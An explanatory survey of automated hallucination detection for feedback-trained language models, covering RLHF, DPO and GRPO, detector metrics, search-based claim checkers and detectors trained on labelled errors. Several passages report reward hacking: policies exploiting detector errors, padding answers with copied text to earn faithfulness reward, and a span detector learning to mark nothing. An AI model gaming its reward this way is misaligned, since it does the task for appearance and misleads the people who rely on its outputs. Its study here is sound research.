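# Automated detection of hallucinations in language models trained with human feedback

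## What counts as a hallucination, how feedback training works and where a detector fits

A hallucination is a statement that a language model presents as fact but that is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. An automated detector is a program, often a second language model, that marks the parts of an answer that are probably wrong, without a person having to read every answer. Most models in public use have been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a model learns to produce answers that people, or a model imitating their judgments, rate highly. RLHF made models far better at following instructions, but they still hallucinate.

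### Two cases

Suppose someone asks a model about the Forth Bridge and gets this answer:

> The Forth Bridge carries a railway across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in 1890. John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it. Its frame is wrought iron. UNESCO made it a World Heritage Site in 2015.

The answer contains five claims, meaning single statements that someone could check. Only the claim about wrought iron is false, because the bridge is steel. If the model wrote this from memory, without documents or a search, it is a closed-book answer. A detector then has to check it against facts about the world, using an encyclopedia, a search engine or some indirect sign of the truth.

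Now suppose the user had pasted in a tourist leaflet and asked for a summary. The leaflet describes a steel railway bridge over the Firth of Forth, gives both dates and never mentions the engineers. The same text is now a grounded answer, one that should rest on documents supplied with the question, and two of its claims fail. The claim that the bridge is wrought iron contradicts the leaflet. The sentence about Fowler and Baker is true, but the leaflet does not support it. If the leaflet contained a misprint, a detector that checks only against the leaflet would pass any answer that copied the mistake. *Can LLMs Detect Intrinsic Hallucinations in Paraphrasing and Machine Translation?* (2025) defines faithfulness and factuality hallucinations independently of each other. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the source, whether or not it is correct, and a factuality hallucination is false,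 whatever the source contains.

Researchers often call the grounded case "intrinsic" and the closed-book case "extrinsic", but they define the boundary differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses "intrinsic" only for direct contradiction, such as a summary saying the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine that the article says it approved. By that definition, the sentence about Fowler and Baker is extrinsic. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also count unsupported additions as intrinsic, which would include the same sentence.

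Bang and colleagues' more important disagreement with common usage is that they judge closed-book answers against the model's training data and treat truth about the world as a separate matter, which they call factuality. In one of their examples, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked about the latest Summer Olympics and names Tokyo. The answer is wrong because it is out of date, but it matches the training data, so they do not count it as a hallucination. They make this distinction because teaching a model to decline when it is unsure prevents invention but adds no knowledge, while giving it up-to-date documents adds knowledge.

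But hardly anyone outside a model's developer can search its training data. Even the HalluLens benchmark uses Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it. A user who gets the answer "Tokyo" has also been told something false. The broader definition, under which a closed-book answer is a hallucination if it is false about the world, fits what detectors can check. The choice of definition still affects any published score, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks in general. That study tests grounded and closed-book answers separately. For grounded answers it uses RAGTruth, a collection in which people marked the unsupported words, and for closed-book answers it uses the three closed-book tasks from HalluLens.

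### How RLHF works

The standard method comes from InstructGPT, a family of OpenAI models that Ouyang, Wu and colleagues presented in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They began with GPT-3, which had only learned to predict the next piece of text. About 40 hired contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, which produced a starting model.

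Next, a contractor ranked four to nine sampled answers to each prompt. A ranking of four answers gives six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data itself was noisy.

A second model, the reward model, then learns to predict these choices. It reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of people preferring answer *a* to answer *b* depends only on the gap between the two scores. The logistic function σ turns that gap into a probability between 0 and 1. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer *a* and a rejected answer *b*, the loss that training tries to reduce is

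loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

where *r* is the reward model's score. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the predicted probability of the human choice is σ(1), or 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. With the scores swapped, the loss is 1.31, and training pushes them back towards the human ranking.

This formula has no term for truth. If a contractor prefers the fluent answer about the Forth Bridge to a clumsier one that correctly says "steel", training on that preference raises the score of the incorrect answer. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors mark, yes or no, whether an answer contained a hallucination, but they trained the reward model only on the rankings. They prioritized helpfulness to the user in the training data, but told contractors to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations.

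In the last step, the model under training, called the policy, answers a fresh set of prompts. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm, in this case proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model is only reliable on text like the text it learned from, so a policy that wanders far from the starting model can collect high scores for bad answers. The objective therefore includes a penalty for drifting:

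objective = average of [ r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) ) ]

Here π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives to answer *y*, π₀(y | x) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. If an answer is ten times as likely as under the starting model and β is 0.1, the penalty is about 0.23 points of reward. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point. A smaller β lets the policy change more to increase reward.

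The penalty is also meant to keep the policy's answers varied, because the policy might otherwise converge on a single high-reward answer, according to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023). This variety matters for detection because some detectors estimate a model's uncertainty from how much its repeated answers differ.

### GRPO, DPO and feedback from graders

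PPO normally needs an extra network, the critic, to estimate how much reward to expect, but group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does not. In GRPO, the policy writes a group of answers to one prompt. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) defines each answer's advantage as its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. *DeepDiver* (2025) describes the group average as a moving baseline. For example, if the reward is the share of supported claims and four answers about the bridge score 1.0, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14, so the advantages are roughly +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. The advantages reflect only differences within the group. If all four answers contain the same false claim and are otherwise equally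 good, their rewards are equal and do not steer the policy away from the error.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) also drops the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the penalized objective above, for which the best possible policy has an exact formula. Rearranging this formula gives an answer's reward in terms of the policy itself, as β log(π/π₀) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared, so β log(π/π₀) can replace the reward in the pairwise loss. DPO is then ordinary training on a fixed set of pairs, with no need to generate new answers. Each update makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, with the largest changes on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. But if the preferred answer contains a falsehood, the update makes the falsehood more likely too.

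The comparisons used in feedback training are now often made by a grader, meaning a language model instructed to judge another model's answer, instead of a human. In *Lecture 7* of the course that goes with the textbook, Lambert writes that AI feedback "became the default" after early doubts, and estimates its cost at less than a cent per prompt, against one to ten dollars or more for a human judgment. Lambert also gives a rule of thumb that human preferences are noisy but have little bias, while model preferences are consistent but can carry systematic errors into the data. Leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage. They also combine preference training with rewards that a program can verify, such as the answer to a mathematics problem. Few claims in a long factual answer come with an answer key, so a detector has to check them instead.

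### Where a detector can enter

One place for a detector is in preparing the training data, before preference training begins. FLAME does this by ranking a model's answers to factual questions by factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports. It is one of five methods that Amatya, Setty and colleagues re-ran in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026). The answer about the Forth Bridge scores 4/5, or 0.8, when checked against the world, and would rank below a version that said "steel". DPO then trains the model on the ranked answers. FLAME ranks the answers only once, so as the model changes during training, the rankings describe answers that it may no longer give.

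A detector can also supply the reward during training, either in place of the reward model or alongside it. KnowRL, another of the five methods, includes a correctness score in its reward, giving +2 for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and +1 for declining to answer. The policy therefore earns more on average by abstaining when its answer would probably be wrong. Because the detector judges new answers as the policy produces them, its labels stay up to date, but the policy can also learn to exploit the detector's errors.

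Developers can use a detector to compare successive versions of a model by giving each version the same prompts and measuring the share of answers or claims that the detector flags. Ouyang and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind by hand. On tasks such as summarization, where the output should contain only information from the input, their contractors found hallucinations in 21% of InstructGPT's answers and 41% of GPT-3's. An automatic detector makes it practical to repeat such a count throughout training, but the counts are comparable only if the detector is equally accurate on every version.

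Finally, a detector can flag claims while the model is in use, before a person relies on them. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes a system, built at the interpretability company Goodfire, that fills several of these roles. A grader with web search first labels claims in a model's long answers as supported or hallucinated. Small classifiers called probes, which read the model's internal activations, are trained to reproduce those labels at a fraction of the cost. When a probe flags a claim, the model maintains, retracts or corrects it, and other probes score the result. That score is used to compute the reward during training and to help choose the best of several attempted corrections when the model is in use.

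A detector's false alarms do more harm in training than in use. A false alarm in use gives one reader a needless warning, but if the detector's output is part of the reward, the same error trains the policy to avoid a true statement and can recur thousands of times in a training run.

### Measuring a detector

Suppose a detector examines 1,000 claims, of which 100 are hallucinations, and flags 120.

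| | Hallucinated | Correct | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Flagged | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of flags that are real hallucinations, here 80 of 120, or 67%. Recall is the share of real hallucinations that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false alarm rate is the share of correct claims that it flags, here 40 of 900, or 4.4%. A detector's precision differs from factual precision, which scores an answer.

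A detector's precision depends heavily on how common hallucinations are. If a better model produces only 20 in 1,000 claims, and the detector keeps the same recall and false alarm rate, it will catch 16 of them and raise about 44 false alarms, so its precision falls to about 27%. Precision measured on one model may therefore be a poor estimate of precision on another.

Most detectors return a score, and a chosen threshold determines which claims are flagged. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, evaluates the scores without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucination scores higher than a randomly chosen correct claim, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1 is perfect. If two hallucinations score 0.9 and 0.4 and three correct claims score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the hallucination scores higher in five of the six pairs, for an AUROC of 0.83.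 AUROC does not depend on how common hallucinations are, which makes detectors easier to compare. However, a detector with a high AUROC can still have poor precision when hallucinations are rare.

A detector is calibrated if the probabilities it gives match how often claims turn out to be hallucinations. For example, about 70% of the claims it rates as 70% likely to be hallucinations should be hallucinations. Prasad and colleagues checked their probes for calibration as well as AUROC, and a detector can do well on one measure and badly on the other. Halving all of a calibrated detector's scores would leave the order of the claims, and therefore the AUROC, unchanged, but the detector would then understate the risk. Calibration is necessary if a reward uses the score as a probability, but not if the score is only used to list the most suspicious claims for a human editor.

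### What is in dispute

Researchers disagree about which signal best detects hallucinations. Some check each claim against documents or search results. Others train detectors on mistakes that people or graders have labelled. A third group measures the model's own uncertainty, using probes or semantic entropy, a measure of how much the model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. Whichever signal a developer uses, four questions remain open: whether preference training weakens the signal, how often detectors are right, whether a detector can serve as a reward without the policy learning to exploit its errors, and whether a drop in the measured hallucination rate shows that the model has improved.

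## The case for checking each claim against outside evidence

The main reason to check claims against outside evidence is that the evidence does not depend on the model. If a model claims that the Forth Bridge is made of wrought iron, a detector that finds a reliable page on the bridge's steel construction can flag the claim, however confident the model was. The page also stays the same when further training changes the model. The method needs no access to the model's internals, so it works on text from any system. A reader who doubts a flag can open the page and check.

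Models that judge claims from memory miss many errors. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *EAVer* using FaStFact-Bench, a set of long answers whose claims people had labelled. Without search, the small open model Qwen3-8B accepted 90% of the unsupported claims. After the team trained it to search and weigh what it found, it accepted 36%. Some of that drop comes from the training rather than the evidence. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, accepted only 42% without search.

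A trail of evidence helps even experts. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check sentences from AI-written research reports in their own fields, with some claims whose answers were already known hidden among them. Working alone, the specialists judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. Language models then searched the literature and submitted a verdict with evidence wherever they disagreed with a claim's current label, and the specialists decided which side had the better case. After four rounds, the specialists' accuracy was 90.9%. Part of the gain came from the models improving between rounds, but the specialists were clearly better at judging evidence than at finding it themselves.

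A citation in the answer does not replace this check. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found that the search engine PerplexityAI gave citations for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones. They also argued for judging a statement against a source that its readers trust rather than a single global truth. The verdict then depends on the choice of source as well as the answer.

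### From an answer to a set of verdicts

The usual method has five steps. First, a model extracts the claims. The answer about the Forth Bridge contains five claims, but a stricter splitter would count six by turning "John Fowler and Benjamin Baker designed it" into one claim per engineer. Splitting can also lose meaning. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) gives the example of a sentence saying that winning a 1968 karate championship "solidified" Chuck Norris's reputation. Evidence for the win and evidence for the reputation do not show that the win solidified the reputation.

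Next, a model rewrites each claim so that it makes sense on its own. "It opened in 1890" is useless as a search query, so it becomes "The Forth Bridge opened in 1890." The system then looks up the rewritten claim with a search engine or in an index of trusted documents. VeriScore, a metric built by Song and colleagues, searches Google and keeps up to ten results, each with a title, a link and a snippet (the few lines of text shown under the link).

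A model then compares the claim with the results. Under Song and colleagues' rules, a claim is supported only if the results support every part of it and contradict none. It is contradicted if the results contradict some part and nothing supports that part. Every other claim is inconclusive, including one on which two pages disagree. Annotators who applied these rules to 320 claims marked 55% as supported, 2.8% as contradicted and 42% as inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, Song and colleagues merged the last two groups as "unsupported". Most later checkers also give just two verdicts.

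The last step combines the verdicts into a score for the whole answer, most simply its factual precision.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Most fact-checking research before 2023 dealt with single claims, and researchers who scored longer texts often labelled whole sentences. Min and colleagues found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information, so they scored "atomic facts" instead, which are short statements with one piece of information each. They asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check every fact against Wikipedia. The supported share was 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI.

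Checking each biography by hand cost about $4, which led to the automatic version. InstructGPT splits the biography into facts, a retriever fetches Wikipedia passages, and another model reads the passages and each fact, then answers the question "True or False?" The best variant for each system came within two percentage points of the human average, but errors on individual facts can cancel out in an average. ChatGPT was the better judge of individual facts, but most of its mistakes were accepting unsupported ones, so its averages were often too high.

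FActScore assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. *OpenFActScore* (2025), a version built on open models, restates these assumptions. Biographies checked against Wikipedia come close to meeting them, but answers about history or economics often do not. FActScore also does not penalize answers for saying very little.

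SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues published in 2024, extended FActScore's method beyond biographies. FActScore could leave pronouns in its claims because it compared every claim with the article on one known person. SAFE searched Google instead, so it added the step of rewriting claims to replace pronouns, then checked that each claim was relevant to the question. It also added a recall term to the score. But Song and colleagues found that SAFE still used FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged and extracted everything, including "My grandpa assembled a TV" and "3.2 is a number."

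VeriScore extracts only verifiable claims, which Song and colleagues define as descriptions of a single event or state with the details needed to identify it. It leaves out advice, opinions and fiction. The extractor receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can resolve pronouns without a separate rewriting call. Three annotators compared VeriScore's claim lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgments. Song and colleagues concede that their definition of "verifiable" is provisional.

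### Precision, recall and length

Let *S* be the number of supported claims in an answer, *T* the total number of claims and *K* a fixed budget, meaning the number of supported claims that earns full marks for coverage. Then

P = S / T

R_K = min(1, S / K)

F1@K = 2 · P · R_K / (P + R_K)

*P* is factual precision. R_K is called recall, but it measures only whether the answer contains enough supported claims, not whether it contains the right ones. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is low if either is low and zero when *S* is zero.

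The table applies these formulas to the five-claim answer about the Forth Bridge, a single true sentence about the bridge's opening date, and an imaginary answer with 20 claims, six of them unsupported.

| Answer | T | S | P | F1@5 | F1@20 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Five claims, one false | 5 | 4 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| One true claim | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Twenty claims, six unsupported | 20 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.70 |

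Precision alone would rank the single sentence first. The recall term corrects that but introduces a bias towards long answers. With *K* at 20, the long answer scores more than twice as high as the original one, though it contains six times as many unsupported claims. Song and colleagues acknowledge that F1@K has this bias and say it is debatable whether longer answers are better.

Researchers have no agreed way to choose *K*. SAFE bases it on the lengths people prefer. Bang and colleagues report that the same GPT-4 Turbo answers score 95.0 with *K* at 64 and 66.4 with *K* at 178. VeriScore uses the median number of claims per answer across all the models tested, separately for each type of question. Adding a model to the comparison can therefore change every other model's score, and Amatya and colleagues saw F1@K move by more than 0.1 on identical answers when the set of models changed.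 *Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes *K* as the expected number of correct claims for the subject area.

The formula for F1@K also varies. *VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) defines recall as min(1, T/K), which gives credit for unsupported claims too. Under that definition, the five-claim answer's F1@20 rises from 0.32 to 0.38. Answers with no claims need a separate scoring rule because their precision is 0/0. Amatya and colleagues score them as zero. One of the models they trained gave mostly one-word replies, and leaving out its answers without claims would have raised its precision from 0.101 to 0.781 on one test set. An F1@K score is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports *K*, the average number of claims and how often the model declined to answer.

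### Checkers that decide when to search

By 2025 the main complaint about the pipeline was that it was slow. For a typical answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, Rajendhran and colleagues counted 14 calls to the extractor, 23 searches and 23 calls to the judge, which together took about 100 seconds. Their replacement, VeriFastScore, searches once per sentence, then gives one eight-billion-parameter model the whole answer and about 4,000 tokens of search results. The model lists the claims and their verdicts in a single pass. VeriFastScore runs 6.6 times as fast, and its scores for individual answers correlate at 0.80 with VeriScore's. Because it was trained on VeriScore's output, that correlation measures how closely it imitates VeriScore rather than how accurate it is.

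Other systems changed how they search for evidence. FIRE searches again when the first results do not settle a claim. FaStFact, as *ElementCheck* (2026) describes it, skips the search for claims that the judge is already confident about and reads longer stretches of documents instead of snippets. Huang and colleagues' agent checks research reports, where the evidence may lie deep in a paper. It reads the whole report for context, plans several queries, summarizes the documents it finds, and then queries each document for details that the summary left out. If there is still not enough evidence, it starts another round. On their benchmark it was 27.5 percentage points more accurate than SAFE, although the benchmark's labels had changed in response to evidence from agents of this kind.

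Zheng and colleagues trained a single model to run the whole process. It groups claims about the same person, place or event, runs a search for a group only if it has low confidence in at least one of the group's claims, and writes a short memo of the results to reuse when checking later claims. For the Forth Bridge, one search could settle all five claims. The table gives their results on FaStFact-Bench, except that the number of searches is averaged over that benchmark and a second one. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for finding supported claims and finding unsupported claims.

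| Method | Searches per answer | Unsupported claims accepted | Macro-F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SAFE | 106.9 | 65.6% | 62.1 |
| FIRE | 37.7 | 48.1% | 69.3 |
| FActScore | 35.9 | 47.4% | 64.6 |
| VeriScore | 19.2 | 50.3% | 60.9 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 36.3% | 65.0 |
| EAVer (Qwen3-8B) | 3.1 | 35.9% | 74.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, no search | 0 | 42.1% | 72.2 |

SAFE searched the most but accepted the largest share of unsupported claims, so more searching did not mean better checking. The last row counts against this approach, because a strong model working from memory, Claude Opus 4.8, beat every older pipeline on Macro-F1. Its advantage did not hold on the second benchmark, where it accepted 69% of unsupported claims and EAVer accepted 42%, though training on data from that benchmark's source helped EAVer. A strong model's memory probably covers well-documented subjects and fails on obscure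 or recent ones, where readers most need the check.

### When the documents come with the question

A grounded answer comes with its evidence, so the checker doesn't have to search for any. It only has to estimate the probability that a passage supports a sentence. Large models can do this, but *MiniCheck* (2024) showed that a model with 770 million parameters does it almost as well as GPT-4. On LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark of ten human-labelled datasets, MiniCheck reached a balanced accuracy of 74.7%, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Balanced accuracy averages the share of supported claims that a checker passes and the share of unsupported claims that it catches, so guessing scores 50%. Checking the benchmark's 13,000 claims cost $0.24 with MiniCheck and $107 with GPT-4.

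The gain came mostly from the training data. For each fact in a claim, GPT-4 wrote two sentences that support the fact only when read together. It then wrote a document containing all the sentences, which served as a supported example. Leaving out one sentence of a pair gave a nearly identical document that no longer supports the claim. Looking for shared words is not enough to tell the two documents apart, so the model has to learn to combine sentences. A second method removed sentences from real documents in a similar way. The two methods produced 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from an existing dataset.

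MiniCheck scores each sentence against each document separately and keeps the highest score. Suppose the only document is the tourist leaflet, and the sentence about the opening date scores 0.97, the one about Fowler and Baker 0.12 and the one about wrought iron 0.03. MiniCheck would flag the last two. If the user also supplied a page naming the engineers, the second score would rise and the flag would disappear. This method wrongly rejects a claim if half of its support is in one document and half in another, and a document that contradicts a claim has no effect once another document supports it.

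Checking whole sentences worked about as well as checking separate claims. Splitting sentences into atomic facts raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points and lowered MiniCheck's by 1.4. Splitting still helps a search engine find the right page, so it makes more sense for closed-book answers, where the evidence has to be found first.

The developer has to set a threshold score below which the checker flags a sentence. MiniCheck uses 0.5 for every dataset, because developers working with new material usually have no labelled examples for tuning. Tuning the threshold for each dataset gave qualitatively similar results, since most checkers' scores lie close to 0 or 1. If the scores are calibrated, the developer can also derive the threshold from how bad each kind of mistake is. Let *p* be the probability that the evidence supports the sentence, *m* the loss from passing an unsupported sentence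 and *f* the loss from flagging a supported one. Passing the sentence has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*m* and flagging it has an expected loss of *pf*, so the developer should pass it when *p* is at least *m*/(*m* + *f*). If passing an unsupported sentence is four times as bad as flagging a supported one, the threshold is 0.8.

Later checkers have improved on MiniCheck by a few points. In *ThinknCheck*, Rao, Han and Callison-Burch (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model to write a short rationale before its verdict. The model scored 78.1% on LLM-AggreFact, against 77.4% for a seven-billion-parameter MiniCheck, but only 57.5% when trained without the rationales. Part of its lead over MiniCheck may come from training on the benchmark's development examples. On claims that required arithmetic, it scored 52.2%, which is close to guessing.

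In 2026 several companies released "decision models", which answer a fixed question with a probability and generate no text. In mid-November five of them held the top places on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard, and the best scored 79.5%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) describes a commercial system that matched that score. It combines three models and stores every answer, so a reviewer can trace a verdict to the passages behind it. The system counts evidence against a claim only when two models agree. Compared with the strictest of the three models alone, it passed 2.7 points more of the supported claims and caught 2.0 points fewer of the unsupported ones. These two differences nearly cancel in balanced accuracy, so two checkers with the same score can suit quite different uses.

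### Objections and replies

A claim without supporting evidence is not necessarily false. Song and colleagues rechecked 15 inconclusive claims by reading the full web pages and searching further. Two were too vague to check, and one was true, but the snippet had left out the part of the page that proved it. For the other 12, they found nothing except weak evidence against one. Some graders nevertheless count unsupported claims as false. *ClaimCheck* (2025), for example, prompts its judge to mark a claim as refuted if no credible source supports it.

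The size of the problem depends on the source of evidence. When Amatya and colleagues re-checked biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of the web, precision fell by about 20 points and the ranking of the models changed. The article passages supported only two fifths of the claims that web search had supported. *FactAlign* (2024) reports that replacing Google with Wikipedia in SAFE had very little impact, with correlations of 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for unsupported ones. The two results are compatible because a correlation can stay high while every score falls, and because FactAlign's retriever could use more than one article per answer.

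The objection does not apply to grounded answers, where an unsupported statement is a hallucination by definition. For closed-book answers, the best reply is to separate "contradicted" claims from "inconclusive" ones, as Huang and colleagues do, and to present inconclusive claims as still needing checking. The usual two-way verdict discards this distinction, which matters in practice because Amatya and colleagues' human audit found VeriScore's rejections much less reliable than its acceptances.

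Evidence also cannot show that a claim is worth making. If the answer about the Forth Bridge added five true but pointless claims, such as "The Forth Bridge is a bridge", its precision would rise from 0.8 to 0.9 even though the error remained. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in roughly two fifths of the biographies from every model that answered at length. Removing these claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on more general questions.

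A relevance filter could remedy this, but relevance is hard to judge. In Song and colleagues' test, SAFE's filter removed 11% of 211 claims, and more than half of the removed claims were relevant. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a narrower test for answers grounded in documents. The checker runs a second time with the question in place of the documents. If the question alone supports a sentence, as with "The song was released" in reply to a question about a song, the sentence needs no evidence and gets no credit. This test catches sentences that add nothing to the question, but it misses true statements that are off topic.

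Search can also return the wrong pages. *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026) compares three ways of giving the same model evidence on 63 claims from AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims that professional fact-checkers had investigated. The model was 38.1% accurate with one round of retrieval, 47.6% with a second round for the claims it could not settle, and 87.3% with the evidence the fact-checkers had used. Poor retrieval therefore caused far more errors than poor judgment. The benefit of the second round is less certain, because the difference was six claims, and the second round slightly reduced accuracy on 55 claims about climate.

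Better retrieval helps only if the retrieved pages are reliable. A page can be outdated or one-sided, and Huang and colleagues warn that support from one text is not the same as scientific consensus. Checking against outside evidence does at least let a reader see when a verdict rests on a poor page and discard that verdict, but this does not help when a program uses the verdicts without a reader.

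The last objection is that checking takes a lot of time and computation. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that checking one answer took 198 seconds and 52 searches with FActScore, and 235 seconds and 33 searches with VeriScore. Running the steps in parallel cut both times to about 11 seconds, but barely changed the number of searches or the amount of text to process. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) needed 32 H100 GPUs for the checker alone to run VeriScore fast enough for training.

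Small checkers such as MiniCheck need little compute to judge claims, and EAVer's grouping removes most of the searches. Three searches per answer are manageable for a person reading a report, but a training run that scores millions of answers still needs millions of searches. This is one reason some developers train probes to predict the search-based verdicts.

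## The case for training a detector on labelled mistakes

To train a detector on labelled mistakes, people or strong models given ample time first mark the errors in a large set of answers. A smaller model then learns to predict those marks. The slow work of labelling happens once, and the small model can then check any number of answers without having to search for evidence each time.

RLHF already depends on a reward model that learns from human rankings and then scores answers nobody has read. If a model can learn something as vague as overall quality, it should also be able to learn the narrower task of spotting false or unsupported statements, given enough labelled examples of them. Checkers that compare statements with evidence, such as MiniCheck, also learn from labelled examples. Theory also supports training on mistakes, because a detector trained only on true statements cannot,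 in general, determine whether a model produces false ones.

### From overall preferences to marked errors

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI collected labels for this purpose. The company gathered ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as untrue, collected further labelled comparisons and used them to train its reward models. These labels were for closed-book answers, while GPT-4 produced the training data for grounded ones.

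The model first answered a prompt, then received its own answer with an instruction to list every hallucination in it. If it listed any, it rewrote the answer without them and checked the rewrite in the same way. If that check found none, OpenAI kept the original and the rewrite as a comparison pair, with the rewrite marked as better. Otherwise the process repeated, up to five times. For the summary of the tourist leaflet, an ideal pair would differ only in the claims about wrought iron and the engineers, so the reward model could not learn to prefer the better answer for its style.

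But the pairs are only as good as GPT-4's lists of errors. An error that GPT-4 overlooks stays in both answers, so the reward model learns nothing about it from the pair. If GPT-4 lists a supported claim by mistake, the reward model learns to prefer answers that omit it. OpenAI reported that its measures against hallucination raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, from about 30% to about 60%, but it gave no separate figure for the pairs.

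A comparison pair still produces one score for the whole answer. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, asked annotators to mark the faulty text itself. The answers came from a small model, T5-large, which had received relevant passages with each question. The annotators marked text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, marked facts that were wrong or that the passages did not support, and noted missing information. The team trained a separate reward model for each of these three categories and combined them:

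reward at token *t* = Σₖ wₖ Rₖ(x, y, j) − β log( π(t) / π₀(t) )

A token is a word or part of a word. The sum adds the scores from each reward model *k* for any stretch of text *j* that ends at that token, weighted by wₖ. The last term is the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. The factuality model scores each sentence +1 if it has no error and −1 if it has one, and its weight was 0.5. In the summary of the leaflet, the sentences about wrought iron and the engineers would each lower the reward by 0.5, and the other three would each raise it by 0.5. An ordinary reward model would give a single score at the end, and the training algorithm would have to infer which sentences had lowered it.

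The factuality model classified 77.8% of sentences correctly, with an F1 score of 67.5. Many of its mistakes were on sentences that paraphrased the passages heavily. Wu and colleagues also trained an ordinary reward model on the same workers' preferences, and it predicted those preferences only 57.2% of the time. Marking errors took about six minutes per question and cost $1.65, the same as ranking four answers. The annotators rarely agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained one.

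The policy trained on the marked errors made fewer factual errors than the one trained on preferences. Annotators also preferred its answers overall in 30.5% of cases and the other policy's in 24.5%, with ties in the rest. But the factuality reward was not enough by itself. Without the relevance model, answers became about three quarters longer because the policy copied large parts of the passages. Each copied sentence earned another 0.5 points because it was faithful.

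Language models have since taken over much of the labelling. *RAG-Reward* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2025) used OpenAI's o3-mini to compare 35,000 pairs of grounded answers written by 12 models. It judged hallucination, completeness, length and, for some questions, citation of sources, then chose the better answer overall. People agreed with its choices 81% of the time. A reward model trained on these choices predicted more than 80% of them on new pairs, compared with 75.9% for the best general-purpose reward model. Part of this lead comes from learning o3-mini's labelling preferences, because o3-mini also labelled the test pairs. The final choice also weighs hallucination against completeness, so an answer with an error can still win. The trained model is therefore a better reward model for grounded answers, but not a detector that can identify a particular false claim.

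### Learning to mark the exact words

An editor who knows that a long summary contains an unsupported statement still has to find it. In *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, Su, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a detector called RL4HS to locate such statements. It reads the source and the answer, reasons in writing about whether they agree, and lists the unsupported spans of text. The training data came from RAGTruth, a hand-marked collection of summaries, answers to questions, and business descriptions written from structured data.

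GRPO trains the detector, with span F1 as the reward. Span F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, both counted in characters instead of claims. Suppose a person marked "wrought iron", which is 12 characters long, and the detector marked "Its frame is wrought iron", which is 25. Precision is 12/25, or 0.48, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.65. If the answer contains no hallucination and the detector marks nothing, the reward is 1.

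This reward encourages the detector to mark nothing. On an error-free answer, the detector gets the full reward by listing no errors. On an answer with an error, it has to find the right characters, and small mistakes about where a span starts or ends greatly reduce the reward. Su and colleagues found that predictions of "no hallucination" received higher advantages on average, whether or not they were correct. As training continued, precision stayed high but recall fell, because the detector increasingly avoided marking anything.

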